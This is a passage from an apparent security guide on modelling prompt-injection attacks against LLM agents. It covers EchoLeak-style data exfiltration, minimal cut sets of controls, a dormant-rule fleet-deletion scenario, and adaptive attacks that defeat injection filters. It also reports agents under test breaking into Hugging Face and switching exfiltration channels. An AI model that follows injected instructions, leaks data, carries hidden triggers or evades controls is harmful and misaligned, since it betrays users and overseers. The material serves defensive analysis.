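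The clues to what Microsoft changed are second-hand. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public material, write that Microsoft began stripping embedded images, and links in the overlooked notation, from incoming outside content. It also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in certain contexts. Of the things the attack depended on, the image is the one Microsoft most likely removed. Microsoft's July account supports this reading, though it doesn't name EchoLeak. In it, the company describes deterministically blocking data leaks through images after an earlier leak of that kind.

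The fix evidently did not remove every relay from the allowlist. In June 2026 The Hacker News (2026) described SearchLeak, an attack on Copilot that began with one click by the victim. Copilot's answer contained an image address at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and the browser requested it before the software that cleans answers had run. Bing's image search servers then fetched the attacker's address. Bing's domain was on the allowlist that Ravia had printed a year earlier. Microsoft has declared SearchLeak fully mitigated too.

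### The spam business and its banks

Aim Security's researchers needed what Ravia calls "some tedious digging" to find a usable relay, and little else is known about how hard a relay is to replace. Researchers have collected this kind of evidence for email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) traced sales from the advertisement to the payment and examined whether sellers had many cheap alternatives or only a few at each stage. Savage (2013), one of the researchers, described the aim as finding the resources with the "highest switching cost for adversary".

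The researchers collected web addresses from spam between August and October 2010. Seven feeds came from outside partners, and others came from captive copies of the programs spammers use to send mail. Together the feeds held 968.9 million addresses at 17.8 million distinct domains. Automated crawlers recorded the servers behind each site and visited its pages. The researchers then grouped similar pages, picked out those selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software, and identified the sales organisations behind them. Finally, they made more than 100 purchases to learn which banks took the money and who shipped the goods.

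One purchase shows how many parties a sale involved. A network of hijacked computers delivered an advertisement for Viagra, which linked to a domain that a Russian company had registered nine days earlier. The domain's name server was in China and its web server was in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from a supplier in India.

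Most of those parties were easy to replace, but the banks were not. *Priceless*, published a year later by some of the same researchers, reports that three banks handled payments for the sites advertised in over 95% of the spam emails studied (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012). Krebs on Security, a security news site, used a different measure, reporting the figure as 95% of the card transactions for the medicines that the researchers bought. According to the project page at ICIR, a Berkeley research group, a single Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the purchases.

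McCoy and colleagues also explain that the number of banks mattered because a seller can replace a lost domain name within minutes for a few dollars, but may spend weeks replacing a lost bank. Losing a bank may also mean forfeiting hundreds of thousands of dollars, because the payment companies that serve risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days.

#### What happened when the banks refused

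The 2011 paper suggested that banks issuing cards to Western customers refuse certain payments to the banks that served spammers. Computerwoche's *Want to stop junk email?* quotes the paper's reasoning that defenders could update a blacklist of those banks with a few undercover purchases, far faster than sellers could find new banks.

In practice the pressure came mainly through the card networks. From June 2011 Visa treated online pharmacies as high-risk merchants. It required banks that signed up new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital, and it increased its fines. Owners of counterfeited brands could buy from a site, trace the merchant account and complain to the card network, which then pressed the merchant's bank to act. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that the researchers saw accounts generally fall out of use within a month of a complaint.

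McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales organisations over two years. They report that a focused campaign caused the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales by credit card. Less careful campaigns against pharmacies had smaller effects. Some sales organisations closed, others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, and fewer orders went through.

The sellers also interfered with the test purchases that defenders needed to identify the merchant account. By 2016, rogue payment processors were using anti-fraud software and shared blacklists to filter out suspected test purchases, according to McCoy (2016).

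A particular bank was a costly dependency, since a determined seller could find another. Accepting credit cards at all was closer to a step that needs someone else's cooperation, because only a bank in the card network can collect the money, and the network can discipline its banks. A seller could still get access by passing sales through another merchant's account or a shell company. Customers could also pay in other ways, though payments through card networks had made up over 95% of one large online pharmacy's revenue.

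High costs were enough to close businesses because the sellers wanted a profit. An outsider who wants one company's bid price may accept costs that would ruin a spammer, so an entry such as "costly" is of little use unless the analyst also records what the attacker stands to gain. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting an end to spam, partly because much of it does not sell goods directly. Banks cannot stop a message by refusing card payments if it never asks for one.

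### Errors in filling in the table

The most damaging error is to record "the model ignores the instructions" as something the defender controls. Even Microsoft, in its July 2025 account, does not count on blocking every injection. The model following the injected instructions belongs in the table as a need that the analyst assumes the attacker will meet.

This error can be hard to notice when a control sounds structural. Reddy and Gujral recommend a "hard separation" between trusted and untrusted text. One of their two proposals for achieving it is to put tags around outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions inside them, which works only if the model complies. Their other proposal, to keep outside email out of answers about internal projects, is much stronger because the retrieval software can enforce it.

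Their chart of defences needs similar care. They call it theoretical and say they ran no experiments, yet they also say a tick means full coverage "in our tests". They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if outside mail never informs answers about internal projects, but the chart marks a similar restriction as failing against zero-click theft. An analyst who borrows entries from a published chart has to check each one against the system being analysed.

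Analysts also tend to overlook third parties, particularly when they start the table from a diagram of the deployer's own network. The anti-spam industry made a similar mistake. Levchenko and colleagues note that most commercial products dealt only with message delivery, which left out the banks.

For AI agents, the missing party is often the company whose servers make the request. ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, used hidden instructions in an email to make the agent search a Gmail inbox and then visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the request left from the service's own machines, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might show no trace of it. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, would be the controller in that row. Listing "deployer's firewall" as the refusal point would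 be a mistake, because the request never passes through it.

Control can change hands after the analyst has filled in the table. A vendor can add a feature to a permitted service, an attacker can gain control of a listed destination, and an agent that can edit its own settings can undo the deployer's restrictions. Each entry therefore needs a date and a note of what would make it wrong. For a domain on an allowlist, the analyst might write "Check again if any service here starts fetching outside addresses." The analyst also has to check for this when first filling in the table, since a service on that domain may already act as a relay.

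## Finding the smallest set of controls that stops every path

Blocking a chokepoint on one path may leave the others open. Suppose the company with the office assistant sets its chat window to load images only from the company's own servers. Path 1 fails at step 6, but the same hostile email can still get the file out by path 2, which doesn't use the browser. Path 3 also still works, because it needs neither the email nor the image.

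Attackers change routes when one closes. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Satoshi Matsuoka of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, recounts in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that the agents sent commands and data through paste sites, file drops and an open proxy, and switched to another channel when one failed.

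The company therefore needs a cut set, a set of dependencies whose removal stops every attack path in the analysis. A cut set is minimal if restoring any one dependency would reopen a path. The analyst has to look at all the paths together to find a minimal cut set.

### Attack trees

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explains the simplest way to do this with the example of a safe. The goal, opening the safe, goes at the top, with four ways to reach it below: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so they hang from an OR node. An AND node needs all its branches. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief has to listen in on the owner and get the owner to say it aloud.

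The analyst marks each item at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR node is possible if any of its branches is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its branches are. In Schneier's illustration, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner are the two attacks that remain possible.

Costs propagate up the tree in a similar way. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch, and an AND node takes the sum of its branches' costs. Schneier imagines thieves without special equipment, whose cheapest attack on a safe is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person more might raise the price of a bribe to $80,000. But the cheapest attack would then cost $60,000, only $40,000 more than before, presumably because the thieves would hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

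Schneier advises giving the finished attack tree to someone else, who may think of attacks the first person missed, and repeating this over several months if necessary. He accepts that an analyst may still miss an attack.

### Attack graphs

When attacks share steps, the analyst has to redraw those steps on every branch of a tree, but an attack graph can show them once. Each point in the graph is a state of the system, such as "the attacker's instructions are in the context", and each arrow is an action that leads to another state. Every route from the starting state to the attacker's goal is an attack. The step tables for the office assistant convert easily into a graph, since each row already has a condition, an action and a resulting state.

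In 2002, Sheyner, Jha, Wing and colleagues wrote software that produces attack graphs from a description of a network. Specialist teams had been drawing the graphs by hand, which the researchers considered impractical beyond about a hundred points. The software uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can reach a forbidden state. An ordinary model checker stops after finding one way to reach that state, so the researchers modified theirs to find every way. Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint the researchers' paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*.

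The method was tested on a small network with two machines behind a firewall and an intruder who wanted full control of the machine running a database. The intruder had four kinds of attack. The most severe gave an outsider full control of a machine in a single step, but an analyst who fixed only that flaw would not have protected the database. The intruder could still have reached it, though not without setting off an alarm. Removing any one of the other three attacks stopped the intruder completely.

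That analysis took about five seconds. When the researchers added two machines, four attacks and some further complications, the graph grew to 5,948 points and 68,364 arrows, and the software took two hours to build it. The graph includes every attack the network description allows, but none that depend on something the description omits.

### The office assistant's eight minimal cuts

The three paths to the confidential file are short enough to analyse by hand. Labelling each main dependency with a letter makes the calculation easier to follow.

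| Letter | What the attack needs | How the company could withhold it | What employees would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Hostile email in the context | Keep outsiders' mail away from the assistant | Summaries of mail from customers and suppliers |
| W | Hostile web text in the context | Let the assistant read only sites where outsiders can't publish | Most web research |
| M | The model follows the attacker's instructions | No reliable way | |
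| S | The assistant can read the secret | Deny it access to confidential files | Answers based on those files |
| I | The chat window loads images from any address | Load images only from listed domains | Some pictures in answers |
| F | The fetch tool contacts any address | Fetch only listed addresses | Help with unfamiliar links |
| P | The harness saves memories without approval | Turn memory off, or ask before each save | Some convenience |
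| X | The mail tool writes to any address | Allow only listed recipients | Mail to new contacts |

Path 1 needs E, M, S and I. Path 2 needs E, M, S and F, and path 3 needs W, M, P, S and X. As an attack tree, this looks as follows:

- An outsider has the contents of the file (AND)
  - M: the model follows the attacker's instructions
  - S: the assistant can read the file
  - The instructions get in and the file gets out (OR)
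    - By email (AND)
      - E: hostile email in the context
      - An automatic request (OR)
        - I: images load from any address
        - F: the fetch tool contacts any address
    - By web page (AND)
      - W: hostile web text in the context
      - P: memories need no approval
      - X: mail can go to any address

The same tree fits on one line, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

theft = M ∧ S ∧ [(E ∧ (I ∨ F)) ∨ (W ∧ P ∧ X)]

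M and S are on every path, so withholding either one stops all three paths. That gives two cuts with one member each, {M} and {S}.

Every other minimal cut leaves M and S in place. Without those two letters, the paths shrink to EI, EF and WPX. The company can stop EI and EF together by withholding E. If it keeps E, it has to withhold both I and F, because either one is enough to get the file out. For WPX, withholding any one of the three letters will do. Two ways of stopping the email paths, combined with three ways of stopping the web path, make six more cuts:

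- {E,W}, {E,P} and {E,X}
- {I,F,W}, {I,F,P} and {I,F,X}

All eight sets are minimal. In {I,F,P}, for example, putting back I reopens path 1, putting back F reopens path 2, and putting back P reopens path 3.

#### The two single-member cuts

Nobody can guarantee {M}, because prompt injection has no complete fix. Matsuoka cites tests of a worm, a self-spreading attack, against the OpenClaw agent system, in which the most specific written warning reduced the worm's success rate only from 65% to 37%. An attacker trying to steal the bid price can send several emails and needs only one to work.

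{S} works, and restricting only a few files may barely reduce the assistant's usefulness. The company could bar the assistant from the folder that holds its bids, as long as the price doesn't also appear in somebody's email. But employees use the assistant to answer questions from the company's files, so barring it from everything confidential would defeat most of the product's purpose.

#### What the other six cost

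{E,W} keeps out all the hostile text in these paths. The assistant could still search files and write to anyone, but it couldn't help with a customer's message or a question about a competitor's website. {E,P} and {E,X} allow web research, but they too cut the assistant off from customers' mail.

The three cuts that include I and F still let the assistant read outsiders' mail. {I,F,W} blocks most of the web. {I,F,X} limits who can receive the assistant's mail. {I,F,P} looks like the best trade-off, since employees lose only some pictures, some links and a little convenience.

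P can be hard to withhold because an agent may have many places where it can write something that it will read again later. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports 31 such places across three agent frameworks, including identity files and lists of scheduled tasks. The agent's normal permissions allowed it to write to all of them. A company that locks the assistant's memory but leaves a task list writable has not withheld P.

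One control can also withhold more than one letter. If the fetch tool accepts only listed addresses, and none of those sites publishes content from outsiders, the list withholds both F and W.

#### The other nine paths

The assistant's two entrances, optional memory and three ways out allow twelve paths, including these three. A path through the memory needs everything the direct version needs, plus P, so any cut that stops the direct version also stops the one with memory. That leaves six direct paths to consider. Each starts with E or W, then needs M and S, and ends with I, F or X.

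If the company leaves one entrance and one way out open, they form a path. It therefore has to close both entrances or all three ways out, unless it can withhold M or S. Only four minimal cuts remain: {M}, {S}, {E,W} and {I,F,X}.

{I,F,P} is no longer a cut, because a hostile email could tell the assistant to find the file and mail it straight to the attacker, with no image, fetch or saved memory. The set looked attractive only while the list of paths was incomplete.

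### Choosing the cheapest cut

The cut with the fewest members may not be the least inconvenient. Suppose the company's managers score the inconvenience of withholding each dependency: 1 point for I, 2 for P, 4 for F, 5 for X, 6 for W and 8 for E. These scores are invented. M and S have no score because the company can't withhold M and has decided to keep S.

| Cut for the first three paths | Cost in points | A path still open among all twelve |
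|---|---|---|
| {I,F,P} | 7 | Hostile email, then mail to the attacker |
| {E,P} | 10 | Hostile web page, then an image request |
| {I,F,X} | 10 | None |
| {I,F,W} | 11 | Hostile email, then mail to the attacker |
| {E,X} | 13 | Hostile web page, then an image request |
| {E,W} | 14 | None |

For the first three paths, {I,F,P} has a lower total score than {E,P}, although it has one more control. For all twelve paths, the company should choose {I,F,X} over {E,W}, again despite the extra control. Different scores could reverse this choice. For example, a company whose assistant never needs to read outsiders' mail would give E a low score and might prefer {E,W}.

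The paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint gives a quick procedure for finding a cut with a low total score. It starts with nothing removed, then removes the remaining item with the lowest score, one at a time, until the attacker can no longer reach the goal. With the scores above and the first three paths, it removes I, P and F, which happens to be the cut with the lowest total score.

With all twelve paths, the procedure adds I, P, F and X. That set stops every path, but it isn't minimal because P is no longer needed. The paper presents the procedure as a way to find a minimal set, but the procedure never removes members that later additions make unnecessary. An analyst should finish by trying to restore each member in turn. Here the company can restore P and spare its employees two points of annoyance. Even with this correction, the procedure finds a minimal set, which may not be the one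 that causes the least total annoyance.

A redundant control can be worth keeping, because a mistake in any one control of a minimal cut reopens at least one path. A company that doubts its mail restrictions might accept the two points for P to make the memory routes harder, though P alone would not stop the direct routes. The calculation assumes that each control completely removes the dependency it withholds, and that assumption has to be judged separately for each control.

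### Why the general problem is hard

Computer scientists call this kind of problem the hitting-set problem. Given a collection of sets, the goal is to find the smallest group of items that includes at least one item from each set. Here each path is a set, its dependencies are the items, and a cut must include at least one dependency from every path.

Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, prove that finding the smallest set of attack steps whose removal blocks every path through an attack graph is equivalent to the hitting-set problem. Both problems are NP-hard. Deciding whether such a set exists within a given size limit is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed set, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

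The number of combinations makes this difficult. Eight dependencies have 256 possible subsets, which a computer can test instantly, but fifty have more than a thousand trillion. There can also be too many paths to list. Jha and colleagues give the example of a graph in which the attacker can use or skip each of a series of steps. With twenty such steps, the graph is still small to draw but allows more than a million combinations.

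This shouldn't deter anyone analysing one agent with a dozen important dependencies. For larger systems, Jha and colleagues describe a greedy method. It picks the item that appears on the most paths, removes those paths, and repeats with the rest. For the assistant's first three paths, with M and S unavailable, it picks E, which appears on two of them, and then W, P or X for the remaining path.

The greedy answer can be larger than necessary. If no item appears on more than d paths, the answer is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d times the size of the smallest cut. This factor is about 3.1 when d is 12 and about 5.2 when d is 100. It limits only the number of items in the cut, which may still be expensive.

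Companies buy controls, and one control may withhold several dependencies from an attacker. Jha and colleagues therefore list the attack steps that each available measure would remove. They first look for a small set of steps, then for a small set of measures that covers it. This two-stage search can miss the smallest set of controls. Suppose a single gateway could restrict the assistant's images, fetches and mail. An analyst who first chose {E,P} because it has only two members would then buy two controls, although the gateway alone would have stopped all twelve paths.

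Checking whether an organisation's chosen controls are enough is much easier than finding the smallest set. The analyst deletes every arrow that the controls block and checks whether any route to the goal remains. Jha and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. The check is worth repeating whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

### A cut for many agents at once

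The office assistant's paths end with one stolen file. In August 2026 Matsuoka applied the same reasoning to a harm that affects a fleet of agents. In his scenario, many agents contain the same hidden rule and behave normally, perhaps for months. Then a message activates the rule, and the agents try to delete every file, code repository and backup within reach. He calls this scenario "Order 66", after the order in the *Star Wars* films that turns an army against its commanders.

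Six conditions have to hold however the attack reaches the agents:

- The malicious rule is present, in the model itself, its memory or its software.
- The rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- Something activates it.
- The harness allows the destructive action.
- That action can reach something important.
- Detection, containment and recovery fail to keep the damage below the scale under analysis.

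These form the common core. The attack also has to reach enough agents, and Matsuoka distinguishes three routes:

| Route | What it needs besides the common core |
|---|---|
| Planted before release | **Release**: a tampered model, add-on or skill reaches many agents. **Broadcast**: the activating message reaches many agents |
| Planted after release | **Seeding**: an attacker gets the rule into the memory or settings of many clean agents. **Broadcast**: as above |
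| Worm | **Spread**: infected agents pass the rule or the activating message to others |

Every route needs all six core conditions, so withholding any one of them stops every route. If the core stays intact, the defender has to block at least one of the remaining conditions in each route. One route also needs release and broadcast, another needs seeding and broadcast, and the worm route needs only spread. The defender therefore has to block spread, plus either broadcast or both release and seeding.

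Each of the six core conditions is a minimal cut on its own. The other minimal cuts are {broadcast, spread} and {release, seeding, spread}. A company that scans every model before installing it blocks at most release, and attackers can still plant the rule in an agent's memory afterwards. If the company also stops agents from messaging each other, attackers can still use seeding followed by a broadcast.

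As with {M}, some of these cuts work only in theory. To remove the first three core conditions, a defender has to recognise a malicious rule or its trigger, or be sure where every piece of content came from. Matsuoka expects these defences to have gaps. He considers removing the last three more promising because ordinary software outside the model can do it. One gate that refuses bulk deletions would stop all three routes, provided no tool or script can bypass it.

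Protected backups also count as a single-member cut, though they don't stop the first deletion. They prevent a local loss from becoming a lasting, fleet-wide one, which is the harm Matsuoka set out to analyse. Backups would not be a cut if the harm were defined as "any agent deletes a customer's file".

A fleet also has better single-member cuts than the office assistant. The assistant must read files to be useful, but very few agents need permission to delete every backup, so withholding that permission does little to limit their usefulness.

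Matsuoka compares four set-ups. A chat-only model might contain the hidden rule and respond to the trigger, but it has no tools to delete anything. An isolated agent with tools could wreck its own disposable workspace, which the operator would then restore. In a fleet with shared memory, broad permissions and no independent backups, all three routes stay open. A hardened fleet cuts each route in at least two places, so one failed control doesn't reopen it.

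#### Evidence for the links and for the chain

Matsuoka also warns against treating evidence for every link as evidence for the whole chain. He cites two attacks that resemble parts of the scenario. In July 2025 an attacker inserted a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, a coding assistant, but a syntax error prevented it from running. In November 2025 a software worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 spread through 796 packages of shared code. It could destroy the files in a user's home directory if it failed to spread and steal data.

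The first attack used a trusted release to distribute an instruction to agents, and the second combined spread with a destructive program. Neither used a dormant rule inside an agent to cause deletions across a fleet. In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case that went through every step, though he concludes that each part is feasible. A step's success rate in one experiment may also change when the step is part of a longer attack on a different system.

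The same caution applies to path 3, whose parts come from two separate MITRE cases. Together they make the path plausible, but they don't show that one assistant would go through all of it in sequence. That plausibility is enough reason for the company to include the path in its calculation, especially if the control costs little, but it would be wrong to tell the board that attackers are already using the path.

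### Two rules for when there is no graph

Many teams that deploy an agent have no list of attack paths and no time to make one. Two rules published in 2025 give them a starting point. Each names three features that are dangerous together, so a team only has to check which of them its agent has.

#### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025 Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions he used to explain EchoLeak. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker, so a defender has to remove one.

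For the office assistant, access to private data is S, exposure to untrusted content is E or W, and a way to communicate externally is I, F or X. Removing one element of the trifecta therefore means withholding S, both E and W, or all of I, F and X. The full set of twelve paths has these same cuts plus {M}, which the company could not have used, so applying the rule gives every usable cut without the need to draw the paths.

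Removing one element of the trifecta stops every path only if the team removes it completely. A company that blocks images and fetches but forgets the mail tool still has all three elements. EchoLeak used a Teams preview service that few people would have listed as a way to communicate with outsiders.

The rule covers data theft and little else. An attacker who wants to delete the company's records doesn't need any data sent out, so the company could close every outbound channel, satisfy the rule, and still have an assistant that follows instructions in a hostile email and deletes everything in a shared folder.

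#### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, drawing partly on Willison's trifecta. The rule's three properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by editing a record or making a payment.

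Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session until there is a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. If its task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check.

Because the third property includes changing state, the rule also covers sabotage and fraud in sensitive systems. Willison liked the rule but objected to the original diagram, which showed it as safe to combine untrusted input with the power to change state. An agent without private data can still do harm if a stranger controls what it posts or changes.

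| Harm | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains a confidential file | Covered | Covered |
| An outsider's text makes an agent delete or alter records in a sensitive system | Missed | Covered |
| An outsider's text makes an agent without sensitive access post spam in the company's name | Missed | Missed |
| An outsider's text makes an agent give its user a false answer | Missed | Missed |
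| An agent deletes files by mistake, with no attacker involved | Missed | Missed |

"Covered" means that following the rule prevents the harm, provided the team has identified every relevant input, permission and channel. If the team relies on human approval instead, protection depends on someone noticing that a request is wrong.

Checking each session separately can miss an attack that passes through shared memory. Suppose the company gives the assistant two kinds of session. Web sessions have no access to company files, and office sessions can use the files and send mail but can't read web pages or outsiders' mail. Each kind appears to have at most two of Meta's properties. But if both share a memory, path 3 still works, because the hostile page plants an instruction in memory during a web session and the assistant obeys it in an office session.

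To apply the rule correctly, the company has to count the saved memory as untrustworthy input when the assistant reads it again. Zha and Wang also place the danger at this point, when the attacker's text re-enters the context of an agent that can take high-risk actions.

Installed components should also be treated as untrusted input, because a tampered skill or model can bring the attacker's instructions into an agent that reads only internal files. A team that counts only emails and web pages as untrusted would pass such an agent under both rules and leave Matsuoka's first route open.

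## Judging whether a control will hold

The office assistant's cut {I,F,X} stops all twelve paths only if the chat window, the fetch tool and the mail tool all block every unlisted address.

### Five tests for a structural control

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, J. P. Anderson described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a protected resource. It must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies these requirements to AI agents. It also applies fail-safe defaults, a 1975 principle under which a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it.

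These ideas lead to five questions about any control:

1. Does it run outside the model?
2. Does every relevant action pass through it?
3. Does it work without recognising the attack?
4. Are its rules, and the facts it relies on, beyond the attacker's reach?
5. Does it refuse when it breaks down?

Even a structural control will let attacks through if some actions bypass it, if the attacker can edit its rules, or if it stops blocking actions when it crashes.

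| Test | Injection classifier | System-prompt rule | Network allowlist | Human approval prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs outside the model | Yes, though it is often a model itself | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every relevant action passes through it | Only if it scans every source of outside text | No, because the model can ignore it | Only if there is no other way out | Only if the harness cannot act without approval |
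| Works without recognising the attack | No | No | Yes | No, because a person has to notice the problem |
| Attacker cannot change its rules or facts | No, because the attacker writes the text it judges | No, because the attacker's text competes with it in the context | Only if the agent cannot edit the list and no listed domain changes hands | Partly, because the attacker may influence what the person reads |
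| Refuses when it fails | Depends on the settings | No | Depends on the settings | Yes, if silence counts as refusal |

An injection can also work on the classifier, because it is a model guarding another model. The classifier is easy to overrate because it is separate software and may scan every message.

The allowlist can pass all five tests, but someone has to check the details first. ShadowLeak's request left from OpenAI's machines, so a customer's allowlist would not have applied to it. An entry can also become dangerous without anyone editing it. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that Brodt and colleagues cite, a domain on the allowlist had expired and anyone could buy it for $5.

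A control can easily fail the last test through an oversight. FIDES is a system that labels data as trusted or untrusted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its deployed form treats data as trusted if somebody forgets the label. An administrator may also have set a network gateway to let everything through during a fault so that staff can keep working.

### The arithmetic of stacked filters

Suppose the company puts three injection filters in front of the assistant and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, so that getting past one filter makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If the wordings that get past one filter get past all three, 10% of attacks still get through, the same as with one filter.

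Most real stacks are probably in between. To find out where, the company needs to know what share of the attacks that pass the first filter also pass the second, and what share of those pass the third. If the answers are 50% and 80%, the stack misses 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4% of attacks, forty times the miss rate for independent filters.

There is good reason to expect different detectors to miss the same attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four detectors, three of which were small language models trained in much the same way, on harmless prompts and known attacks. Combining detectors did not stop the researchers' attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends combining detectors that work by different mechanisms, because an attacker then has to evade several unrelated signals at once. That should make an attack harder to write, but an attacker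 who can test wordings against the combined detectors can still look for one that gets past them all.

Repeated tries matter as much as the miss rate. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% after 693 tries. It takes only 17 tries if the success rate is 4%, and seven if it is 10%.

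Real attempts are rarely independent, but the formula assumes they are. Narisetty and colleagues quote results for injection attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. It overestimates here probably because some tasks were easy to attack and others hard, so many of the later attempts went into the hard ones. The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because an attacker can learn from each failure and reuse wording that works.

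### What adaptive attackers achieve

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. Most published defences had been tested only against fixed lists of known attacks, or against automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve of these defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection.

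All their attacks followed the same loop: propose a text, try it on the defended system, score the result and use the score to improve the next text. One version used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and a third had a language model rewrite the most promising candidates. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 people.

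In the original evaluations of most of the defences, attack success rates were near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two methods that use prompt wording to keep the model on the user's task let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, the most resistant detector, still failed against 71% of attacks. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

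These figures don't give the chance that a single hostile email will work. Nasr and colleagues allowed large computing budgets because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much effort it would take. In the attacks on detectors, their search also had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not have.

Several studies in 2026 also compared fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest success rate, averaged across defences on one small model, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

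#### Stronger attackers, different results

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested newer models at Google DeepMind. Human-written injections from a public contest had succeeded under 1% of the time when reused against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers wanted to know whether this meant that prompt injection was solved.

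The researchers built 100 artificial scenarios in which a model uses tools for a user. In each, the attacker tried to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one, the attacker had to trick a model booking a tutoring session into recording someone's blood pressure. They chose mostly harmless actions so that they would not mistake a model's reluctance to do harm for resistance to injection.

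The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and their best attempts. Together they had up to 320 tries at each scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which no try succeeded:

| Model under attack | 150 tries, weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 150 tries, strongest attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) | Up to 320 tries, strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
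| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

A company that tested Gemini 4 Argon with the weaker attacker would have concluded that no attacks got through. A stronger attacker with more tries succeeded in a third of the scenarios. A resistance figure therefore means little without knowing which attacker was used and how many tries it had, and the figure may fall when better attacking models appear.

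Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini defences that run outside the model, so the table shows results for the models alone. They also ran a smaller comparison with those defences on, using 80 scenarios from an older test and a weaker attacker limited to 25 tries. The attacker succeeded in 6 scenarios. The set-ups differ too much to tell how much of the improvement came from the extra defences.

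A failed attack is also not always evidence that a control will hold. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method for training models to resist injections, which its developers tested with an adaptive attack tool. In most set-ups the tool had no successes to learn from, so it could not improve. The developers did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

#### Structural controls under adaptive attack

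Controls outside the model have faced fewer adaptive attacks, but early results are better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups by an attacker that changed its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually leaked the secrets it protected. Ordinary software that checked each answer before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

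If those attacks had been independent, zero leaks in 15,000 would put the true leak rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. But they came from one adaptive attacker, so another attacker might do better. A filter of this kind has to recognise the secret, though not the attack. A password is easier to recognise than a bid price, which a model could write out in words or split across two sentences.

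Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. They used a small open model and three suites of tasks covering banking, Slack messaging, and office work. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to defeat Progent did no better, at 2.6%.

The researchers are cautious about this result. They work for a security vendor and tried only one kind of adaptive attack, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. Making the injection look harmless to Progent may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. In the office suite, no attack succeeded even without a defence, which lowers all the average attack success rates.

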